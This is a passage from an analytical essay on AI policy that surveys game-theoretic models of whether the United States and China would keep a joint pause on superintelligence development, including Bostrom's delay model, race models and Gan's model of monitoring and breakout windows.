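His simplest model gives people now alive an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If a safe superintelligence kept everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that launching it immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

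(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving 60 in all, the same calculation would put the limit at 33 per cent.

That model compares only two options, now and never. In the next model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work saves more expected years of life than are lost to deaths during that year. The table shows the best delay, calculated from Bostrom's formula.

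| Risk of catastrophe if launched now | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | No delay | No delay | 2.1 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

A long delay makes sense only if safety work progresses at a moderate pace or the danger is extreme. Delay helps little if safety work achieves almost nothing, and it soon becomes unnecessary if the work succeeds quickly.

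In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay is longer if people care less about the distant future or are reluctant to gamble with the years they already have. It is shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better, or if priority goes to the old, sick and poor, who have less to lose and less time to wait. When he also allows for the burst of safety progress he expects near the end of development, the usual result, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

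One simplification biases his model against short delays. It turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of a world population of around eight billion. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, but for the next few years the model overstates deaths during a delay roughly threefold. With a realistic death rate, a 15 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year would justify waiting several years, whereas the table shows no delay.

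In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the model counts only people alive today, so the loss of every future generation does not make extinction any worse in its calculations. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes such a risk.

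Bostrom chose to consider only existing people, and he says that the results do not by themselves support any particular policy. In a preface to the version he posted online, he adds that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. He and Häggström could agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do, because Bostrom's calculation leaves out future people and Häggström thinks they matter. The calculation also depends on factual inputs that nobody can measure yet, including whether superintelligence would bring such long lives and how fast safety work reduces the danger.

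Unlike the fear of losing to China, this objection grows stronger as restraint becomes more effective. If the United States stopped alone, any cure might arrive only a little later, whereas an effective joint halt would delay it for as long as the halt lasted. Bostrom's argument is therefore a serious case against halts of several decades but a weak one against a joint pause of a year or two, and he himself recommends a pause just before deployment.

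### A halt would need intrusive state power

In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop data centre construction. Koopman and Frazier (2026), in *Myopathy of Bernie & AOC's pausing data centers*, replied that this national measure would provide no extra time for safety and would only ration progress through politics. Bostrom extends the worry to a global pause, where the authorities enforcing it might push the future in a totalitarian direction.

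National and international halts carry different dangers. A government that stops its own companies will probably exempt its armed forces, and Bostrom expects the work to move there, with less public oversight and a greater risk that someone uses AI to seize power. An agreement that bound all developers, including military ones, could avoid this. But if every developer stopped, a temporary halt might become permanent by default. Each time the restart date arrived, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer, especially if they were healthy enough to do so.

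Enforcement would not have to be very intrusive at first, because inspecting a limited number of large data centres would hardly affect most citizens. A race threatens liberty too, because of the power it could give the winner.

As training methods improved, the limit on the compute used in a training run would have to fall, and inspectors would have to check smaller and smaller projects. If a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP were cut to a third each year, it would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years. That is still nearly twice what Epoch AI estimates Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, and inspectors could keep to the large data centres. After ten years the limit would be about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of the Kimi K2.5 estimate, and would cover universities and small firms. How far the limit would have to fall is a question of fact, but how much surveillance people should accept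 to prevent a catastrophe depends on their values, and a government's answer may reasonably change as the surveillance spreads.

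## Models of when each side would rather pause than race

Whether either government would keep to a joint halt depends partly on what it could gain by breaking it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picked the payoffs in their games by hand. Other researchers calculate payoffs from a few assumptions about the race, such as how close the rivals are and how much rushing adds to the danger. They can then see which assumption would have to change for both sides to prefer a pause.

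### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.

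The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's chosen safety level, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30 per cent chance of disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and something in between if a rival's AI works. That last payoff falls as enmity between the teams rises. At maximum enmity it is 0, meaning that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

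Lower safety makes a team more likely to win, but also makes its victory more likely to end in disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The table shows the chance of disaster at that equilibrium, calculated from the paper's formulas, for teams with maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2.

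| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals usually make a race more dangerous. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and one of five equal teams expects to win a fifth of the time, compared with half the time for one of two. A little extra speed helps it just as much in the larger field, so it has more reason to be careless. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than haste. Then only weak teams are careless, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

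The risk is higher when teams know where they stand, because some learn that they need to take fewer precautions to win. A team that does not know its position chooses a safety level to suit the average case, while one that knows it is weak cuts corners to have any chance. When every team knows where all the others stand, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the second team, and if that lead is tiny, it must drop nearly all of them to stay ahead.

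However, disaster can be more likely when each team knows only its own capability than when both capabilities are public. With two teams, half the maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, the formulas give a 56 per cent chance of disaster when capabilities are private and 42 per cent when they are public.

For the United States and China, the model's most serious limit is that when enmity is at its maximum, a disaster can never be worse than a rival's victory. Advocates of mutual restraint argue that it can be much worse. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to move away from a dangerous equilibrium, but their equations do not cover such an agreement. Each team also chooses only once, and the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part.

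### What rivals need to know about each other

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to the model and apply it to two states. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. Races are usually less decisive early in research, because nobody yet knows which approach will work. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners on safety.

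Luck also changes the effect of openness. States compete harder when they learn they are close in capability, and less when they learn they are far apart. The first effect is stronger when luck matters little, which makes public knowledge of capabilities more dangerous than secrecy, but public knowledge is safer when luck matters more. In one simulation, the two are equally risky when cutting safety by 0.15 would raise a state's chance of winning an otherwise equal contest from 50 to about 71 per cent.

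Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, the United States had about 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Openness might have prevented that race. But the public launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, when the United States was only months behind, started another one. These cases fit the model but do not test it, since the researchers chose them as illustrations. Building too many missiles is also different from neglecting precautions on a new technology.

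The atomic bomb is a closer parallel to a race that becomes more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans and the British were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States greatly increased its spending on it. If AI follows the same course, the temptation to cut corners will be strongest near the end.

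Mutual restraint depends more on whether each side can see that the other has stopped than on whether it knows how capable the other is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study that problem with two firms, and say the model may also apply to the United States and China. Each firm earns more as its technology improves and less as its rival's does. The more advanced firm's progress creates a risk of disaster that would end both firms' earnings, and the risk disappears when both stop.

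If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both will stop by the time the danger outweighs the profit from further progress, because each knows the other will follow. If they find out too slowly, they may never stop, which makes disaster certain. This can also happen if a firm doubts that its rival is rational. With little trust, both firms race in every equilibrium, while with moderate trust they may either stop at once or race forever.

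Faster detection can backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. Once detection is fast enough, an early stop becomes stable again. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out secret breakout, since a firm that stops can never restart. Their result still qualifies the warning about too much knowledge, because Washington and Beijing could show each other that their large training runs had stopped without revealing how good their best models were.

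### A worked example

An example invented here shows when a joint pause is stable. Two equally capable countries can each race to superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss, in which the rival wins and keeps control of the superintelligence, is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to each country. Racing carries a risk *p* of catastrophe, even if only one country races, and a country that races alone always finishes first. If both pause, they later build the technology safely, and each has an even chance of winning.

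A joint pause is then worth 1 − *W*/2 to each country, and racing alone is worth (1 − *p*) − *pC*. Neither country gains by breaking the pause if

*C* ≥ *W*/(2*p*) − 1.

If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and the risk is 15 per cent, the threshold is about 2.33. The table gives one country's payoffs below and above that threshold, and then with a smaller prize. The last column again shows how confident the country must be in its rival before pausing is the better choice.

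| Assumptions | Both pause | It races alone | Both race | It pauses alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *C* = 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.28 | −0.15 | No level is enough |
| *W* = 1, *C* = 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.18 | −0.60 | 63% |
| *W* = 0.5, *C* = 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 81% |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is an assurance game. In the third row, the catastrophe is no worse than in the first, but the winner's advantage is half as large. This lowers the threshold to about 0.67 and again produces an assurance game. Doubling the risk to 30 per cent while leaving *W* at 1 would lower the threshold by the same amount. A credible promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore encourage restraint as much as doubling the risk would.

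A government that thinks defeat is as bad as extinction has *W* = 1 and *C* = 0, and would keep the pause only if the risk were at least 50 per cent. When *C* is 4, a catastrophe is five times as far below a safe win as defeat is. Many people would rate extinction much lower than that, but someone who expects loss of control to be survivable might not.

The size of the catastrophe, *C*, affects only the decision to break a joint pause. If its rival is already racing, a country that pauses faces the same risk as if it raced, and gives up its chance of winning. Racing is then better by 0.425 when *W* is 1, whether *C* is 1, 4 or 400.

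Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same effect in a model where two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence. A catastrophe would harm both players, so that harm cancels out when each compares going first with coming second. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect a net loss. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything.

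Tan contrasts his result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research institute RAND, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage. He explains that their model covers the choice before a race begins, while his starts with the rival already speeding up. His bleak conclusion therefore depends on what a government believes about its rival. A government has a reason to pause if it thinks that its own restraint could make the rival stop, or that the rival might fail. Tan also finds that the suicide region disappears if the winner shares enough of the prize or faces enough private liability. Between two great powers, sharing is easier to imagine than liability, since neither could easily make the other pay.

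### Four outcomes for a leader and a laggard

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses can still win, which gives it a reason to hold back even if its rival races. Their paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and a third, Dung, co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*. These connections are a reason to look closely at the model's assumptions, though they do not affect the algebra.

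The model has four variables:

- The capability gap (Δ) is the leader's advantage in such things as computing power, research progress and national income.
- The winner's advantage (*W*) runs from 0, where it does not matter who wins, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (*C*) is relative to the value of a safe win and can exceed it.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) determines how reliably the more capable side wins.

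Each state either pauses, which makes its own superintelligence completely safe if it wins, or races, which gives it a speed advantage of 0.15 and a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. The payoffs are the same as in the worked example. With *p* for the 15 per cent risk, *B* for *p*/σ, and *Q* for the rival's chance of winning when both sides do the same thing, a state will keep to a joint pause if

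*C* ≥ (*W*/*p*)(1 − e⁻ᴮ)*Q* − 1.

It will pause even while its rival races if

*C* ≥ ((1 − *p*)*W*/*p*)(eᴮ − 1)*Q* − 1.

For equal rivals, *Q* is one half. If there is also almost no uncertainty, the first formula reduces to the threshold in the worked example. The table gives the cost at which a joint pause becomes stable and the cost at which a joint race stops being stable, calculated from the two formulas.

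| Situation | Joint pause stable from *C* = | Joint race stable up to *C* = |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal rivals, *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader ahead by 0.1, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Leader ahead by 0.2, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

If the cost is below both figures in a row, racing is the only stable outcome. Roussel and colleagues call this case Preemption, and it includes the prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is above both, only a joint pause is stable, which they call Safe Harmony. In the first four rows, a cost between the two figures produces Trust, an assurance game in which the states may settle on either a joint pause or a joint race. In the last row, a cost between 1.4 and 3.6 produces Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races.

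Countries have more reason to race when they are nearly level, because a small gain in speed can decide the outcome. In the first row, a country that races alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent, and one that pauses alone lowers it to 18 per cent. A joint race therefore remains stable until the cost reaches 8.9, about twice the threshold for a leader that is slightly ahead.

Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to sprint is greatest when rivals are evenly matched. In their formulas, this is true for the leader but not for the side that is behind, which is more tempted to break a joint pause the further it falls behind. At a cost of 2, equal rivals could keep a joint pause, but if one side led by 0.1, racing would be the only stable outcome. Although parity makes a race harder to leave, it makes an agreed pause easier to keep. At moderate costs, this counts against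 the plan to get well ahead of China first and negotiate afterwards.

The laggard's temptation to race is clearest when the lead is 0.2 and the cost is 2. If both sides pause, the laggard has a 12 per cent chance of winning. If it races while the leader pauses, it closes most of the gap and its chance rises to 38 per cent. Its racing can cause a catastrophe only if it wins, so the added danger is small compared with the added chance of winning. When the leader pauses, racing is worth 0.21 to the laggard, compared with 0.12 for pausing.

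Even so, the leader does better by pausing. It still wins 62 per cent of the time, and the overall chance of catastrophe is about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both sides race. Pausing is worth 0.51 to the leader and racing 0.45. If the United States is the leader, this is the outcome that American critics of restraint fear, although here Washington would choose it knowingly. But nobody knows how to convert a seven-month lead or 16 times the compute into this model's units, so the formulas cannot show whether the two countries are in this position.

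*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of another model of risky technology races, finds that a laggard waits until it has caught up, rather than gambling, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. The leader may also be able to persuade the laggard to hold back by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Such a pact needs no outside enforcement if both sides gain more by keeping it than by breaking it.

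In Roussel and colleagues' model, greater uncertainty (σ) makes restraint easier, as it does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. When σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, a side that races alone against an equal rival has a 68 per cent chance of winning instead of 82, so it has less reason to accept the danger. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But the two sides' chances of winning always add up to 100 per cent, so σ measures uncertainty about who wins, and the model leaves out the possibility that neither side builds superintelligence.

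The worked example assumes that pausing removes all danger, which is the assumption most favourable to a moratorium. With *W* = 1, the threshold for keeping the pause rises from 2.33 to 3.75 if a joint pause still leaves a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe when the technology arrives, and to 8 if the remaining risk is 10 per cent. If the pause does not reduce the risk at all, no catastrophe is bad enough to justify keeping the pause. The case for restraint therefore depends on how much researchers reduce the risk during the pause as well as on how much leaders fear a catastrophe.

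Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications, including that each state chooses only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. The firms always race when the danger is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can sustain itself, and a firm that slows down alone may merely lose its lead.

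These three ranges resemble Preemption, Safe Harmony and Trust, although they rest on quite different assumptions. The pattern is therefore more credible than any particular threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety research favours pacing, because a firm gives up less speed by keeping step with it. But a race can sustain itself even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI development can, and pacing is harder to maintain when firms hide their internal models.

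### What leaders believe and who decides

In these models, a government has reason to keep a joint pause if it believes that a catastrophe would be much worse than losing the race, that racing makes a catastrophe considerably more likely, and that pausing would make the technology safer. It also needs some confidence that its rival will hold back, unless it would be willing to pause alone. Self-interest therefore does not always require racing, but critics who say it does may still be right about the United States and China, because what their leaders believe cannot be determined from a model.

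Roussel and colleagues recognise that decisions depend on perceptions and argue that governments increasingly fear uncontrolled AI. They cite opinion polls and a 2023 open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, that called for a six-month pause. Later that year President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic risks from frontier AI. By May 2024, ten countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

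This is good evidence of concern but weak evidence that either government is near a threshold, because none of the government measures required a country to give up any capability. In the worked example, governments with *C* = 1 and *C* = 4 could both have supported every measure, even though only the second would keep a joint pause. It would be stronger evidence if a government gave up a real advantage in return for a limit on its rival.

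The two governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose Washington puts the harm from a catastrophe at 4 and Beijing puts it at 1, with the other values as in the first two rows of the example. Beijing would race whatever Washington did. Knowing this, Washington would race too, although it would have preferred a joint pause. Since both governments must fear a catastrophe enough to pause, Washington would have good reason to share its evidence of danger with Beijing.

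Treating each country as a single player leaves out the separate incentives of its politicians and companies. Roussel and colleagues mention the American presidential election every four years, which can make a short-term gain more attractive than a policy that serves the country over decades. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster costs an AI firm only its future profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they also took the losses to society into account. A government could therefore be in an assurance game with its rival while its companies were in a prisoner's dilemma with one another. Even if both governments preferred to pause, each would have to stop its own companies from racing.

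## A model of how long a pause could hold

One-shot race games can show whether two governments would keep a pause on the day it begins, but not whether they would still keep it two years later. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause over time. He finds that it can become harder to keep even if nobody cheats and the gap in capability never changes, because both countries go on adding chips. In his main example, the pause could last about 19 months.

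### How a follower catches up

Gan measures AI capability on a scale from 0, where AI can fully automate software engineering, to 1, where it beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months. The pause begins at 0. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, gives median forecasts for that point ranging from 2027 to 2030. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that also supplies most of Gan's inputs.

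The follower is six months behind, which means that the leader had the follower's present capability six months ago. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's advances to its rival, for instance by distillation. In slightly simplified notation, the follower's progress each month is

*a* × *k*(*t*) × *r*(*F*) + δ × (*L* − *F*).

- *L* and *F* are the capabilities of the leader and the follower.
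- *a* is the speed of the follower's own research at the start, about 13 per cent of the leader's at the same capability.
- *k*(*t*) is the gain from extra compute after *t* months. Compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with its square root, so *k* doubles every 12 months.
- *r*(*F*) is the help that researchers get from their own AI, which rises tenfold between 0 and 1.
- δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, 10.6 per cent.

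At first, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress. Diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month, so once the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy. Six months after the halt, according to the equation, the follower has closed about 61 per cent of the gap, and diffusion adds only two-fifths as much per month as at the start. The follower must increasingly rely on its own slower research to close the rest, which takes another six months. The halted leader therefore stays ahead for 12 months, twice its original lead.

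If research speeds stayed constant, the catch-up time divided by the lead would be

(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*)/*u*,

where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. With almost no diffusion the result is close to 1, so a six-month lead lasts six months. With *u* at 3.9, it is 2.

However, the 12 months is an input to Gan's model. The AI Futures Project estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, and Gan chose δ to match that estimate. His equation shows how a six-month lead could last a year, but it is not evidence that it would. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. For China to take a year to catch up, diffusion would have to supply 94 per cent of its progress if the lead is four months, or 58 per cent if it is eight.

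### Why the response window shrinks

Suppose both countries stop capability research but continue safety research, and the follower secretly restarts after a year. The gap is as wide as before, but the follower has four times as much compute, so its own research goes twice as fast and it catches up in 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it has 16 times the compute and catches up in 5.7 months.

Gan treats this catch-up time as the leader's response window. Inspectors who needed ten months to find a secret project would be quick enough at the start of the pause but too late a year later. The visible lead is therefore a poor guide to how safe the leader is.

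Gan proves that the window shrinks towards zero whenever the follower can do some research of its own and compute keeps growing. His particular numbers determine only how fast it shrinks.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises the same worry about Plan A, the AI Futures Project's draft US–China agreement. Plan A would stop software progress from about 2030 while total compute grew a hundredfold by 2033. "Dry tinder" means the overhang of chips and methods that Bostrom also fears. Forethought cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute would make the race to superintelligence about five times faster, compared with about three times faster under Gan's square-root rule. If the higher estimate is right, the response window shrinks faster than Gan calculates.

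### The agreement game

In Gan's game, the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both first pay for the monitoring, then each decides whether to pause or secretly advance. If only one advances, inspectors may find out in time for the other to restart.

The payoffs come from invented values. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth 4, split equally unless one country breaks out successfully and takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. A successful breakout is worth 3.2, a race 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. Without monitoring,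 these payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma.

Let *m* be the rate at which inspectors uncover a breakout, in findings per month, and *w* the response window in months. They catch a cheat in time with probability 1 − e⁻ᵐʷ. A cheat who is caught ends up in a race worth 1.0, because the other side does better by restarting than by waiting. Cheating does not pay if

*m* ≥ 0.383/*w*.

The figure 0.383 measures the temptation to cheat. It is the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5, where 2.2 is the gain from a successful breakout compared with a race, and 1.5 is the gain from a joint pause compared with a race.

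Monitoring at level *m* reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. Since a joint pause is worth only 1.5 more to each country than a race, neither will accept a level of *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The monitoring needed to deter a breakout equals this limit when the window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. With a shorter window, the two countries would rather race than accept enough monitoring. In general, cooperation is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter a breakout reduces each side's payoff by no more than that side gains from cooperating.

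Deterring a breakout is much easier than preventing one. At the start of the pause, a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, because the possible loss then outweighs the possible gain. But a government that cheated anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of success. Reducing that chance to 10 per cent would lower each side's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times the 1.5 that each gains from a joint pause over a race. The agreement would therefore do little to reassure a government that doubted its rival would weigh the risks rationally.

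Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium after both governments have signed and paid, because each does better by racing if it expects the other to cheat. Monitoring in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, so an agreement can hold if both governments expect it to, but nothing in the model implies that they will expect this.

### How long cooperation lasts

The table follows the main example, a proposed 36-month pause. The last column shows the value of the pause after monitoring costs. Cooperation is possible as long as this value is at least 1.0, the value of a race.

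| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 18.9 in Gan's model, the pause is worth no more than a race. Inspectors could still deter a breakout at month 24, but neither country would pay for the inspections.

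| Change to the main example | Last month of possible cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed | 8.0 |
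| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never begins |
| The leader would win 60% of strategic control in a race | 2.9 |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer, so each side gains more by keeping it and will pay for more monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring almost completely solves the problem. After month 31.8, less than five months of the pause remain, so a side that cheated could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

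A follower with equal compute needs only 4.4 months to catch up, even at the start. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months and an agreement could begin, but Gan's formula implies it would last only about five months. Closer rivals therefore need cheaper monitoring to reach an agreement.

China may be closer in this sense than the main example assumes. Gan's follower does as much of its own research as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. The Institute for Progress estimates that the leading Chinese laboratories have about a sixteenth, or 6 per cent, of the American total. If they use that compute equally well, the square-root rule puts their own research at 25 per cent of American speed, close to the row in which cooperation ends after eight months.

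### When one country slows down alone

Gan also simulates what happens if the leader adopts rules of its own while the follower races. For the first column of results, Gan assumes that the first country to reach the end of the capability scale removes all remaining danger, for example by using its AI to stop the other country's. For the second, Gan assumes that each country's AI remains dangerous until that country reaches the end itself.

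| Policy | Risk of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Risk if both run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader caps its own monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Leader does its AI research with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Leader limits capability research to 5% of compute and gives 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
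| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

If one ignores the follower, a cap on monthly risk lowers the danger from the leader's AI from 75 to 65 per cent. But the cap slows the leader most near the end, when models are most capable. This gives the follower, whose safety research advances half as fast, time to catch up and develop highly dangerous models of its own, so the total risk rises. Requiring researchers to use older models has a similar effect.

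This finding holds only if the first arrival ends the danger. If the two countries keep going until they both arrive, the cap leaves the risk at 99 per cent and the rule on older models reduces it slightly. Slowing down alone can backfire, but a 12-month pause by the leader cuts the risk to 29 per cent in the first column, almost as low as the 27 per cent that Gan calculates for a joint pause of the same length. The main benefit of coordination is that the pause can last longer, since a leader that pauses alone for more than a year loses its lead.

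The AI Futures Project is more hopeful about domestic rules, partly because slower American companies would leave Chinese ones less to copy. Gan's simulations already include that effect. The AI Futures Project also suggests that China might respond with similar rules. Gan's simulations leave out that possibility because the follower in them races on a fixed path.

### What the inputs decide

Gan's model comes from a single-author working paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Solving his equation again gives the same catch-up times of 12.0 and 8.6 months, so the doubts are about the inputs. The AI Futures Project offered the 18-month takeoff and the 75 per cent risk at full speed "for the sake of example". It added that a system of safety assessments might reduce the risk to about 40 per cent, and Gan assumes that a simple pause would achieve the same. He uses that figure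 to set how much protection a month of safety research provides, which he acknowledges nobody has measured. The low risk after a long joint pause therefore follows largely from his assumptions.

The 18.9 months does not depend on these risks, because the game uses its own milder values. If Gan puts the simulated risks into the game instead, a race at the start is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower win than restart. The threat to restart is then empty, and no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. Fear of catastrophe gives both sides a reason to pause, but too much of it can leave each unable to punish the other for cheating. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a 25 per cent risk at full speed, the threat is believable from the first day, but the pause is worth so little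 more than a race that cooperation ends almost at once.

A more basic difficulty is that a breakout may not achieve much. Gan assumes that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower passes it. But if the follower in his model cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the end of the scale first, at month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to copy and must rely on its own slow research. The time it takes to pass the leader therefore matters only if a temporary lead is decisive, for example because it allows a crippling cyberattack.

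Beijing also has reason to fear an American breakout, but Gan fixes China's time to respond at 12 months. If that time also shrinks as American compute grows, and if 12 months of full-speed American progress would be decisive, cooperation ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

The direction of most of these effects is much more reliable than the dates. If compute keeps growing and nothing else changes, the response window shrinks. Cheaper monitoring and a faster response make an agreement last longer. The length of the takeoff hardly matters. When Gan doubles it to 36 months, the last possible month moves only to 19.1. Repeated renewals, which he leaves out, could make cooperation easier, while false alarms could make it harder.

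### Freezing the supply of chips

If growth in compute is what limits how long a pause can hold, freezing compute should remove that limit. Without any growth in compute, Gan's equation gives the follower a catch-up time of about 15 months, however late in the pause it cheats. If it began adding chips at the old rate on the day it cheated, it would need 12 months. Both times are well above the critical window of 6.89 months, so with the other inputs unchanged, cooperation would not break down as the pause went on. But a freeze would not make an agreement possible between sides with equal compute. A follower six months behind with the leader's compute would still catch up in about five months, which is less than the critical window.

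Slower growth in the stock of chips would help too, and the stock may already be growing more slowly than Gan assumes. His six-month doubling time is based on growth in the compute used to train models since the early 2010s. A company can enlarge a training run by using a larger share of its existing chips, so the total stock may grow more slowly than the runs do.

*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes setting limits on chips and models so that anyone who cheated would need at least two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. This period is far longer than Gan's critical window, to allow for errors in the estimate and for slow institutions. The post treats chips and models as partly interchangeable, so the parties could permit a more capable model if they allowed each developer fewer chips. It also suggests destroying some existing models, which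 would be a much greater sacrifice than a pause.

Gan's model leaves out a drawback of a freeze. In his equations, safety knowledge grows with the share of compute used for safety research, not the total amount, so adding chips during a pause increases the danger without improving safety. Forethought thinks more compute could make AI safer, because developers could build large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning people cannot follow.

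Researchers could also keep finding better methods during a freeze on chips, and these are easier than hardware to pass to a secret project. Forethought nevertheless leans towards freezing hardware first and allowing slow progress in software. If that proved a mistake, governments could add chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres and chip factories they had already built.

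## What past restraint between rivals shows

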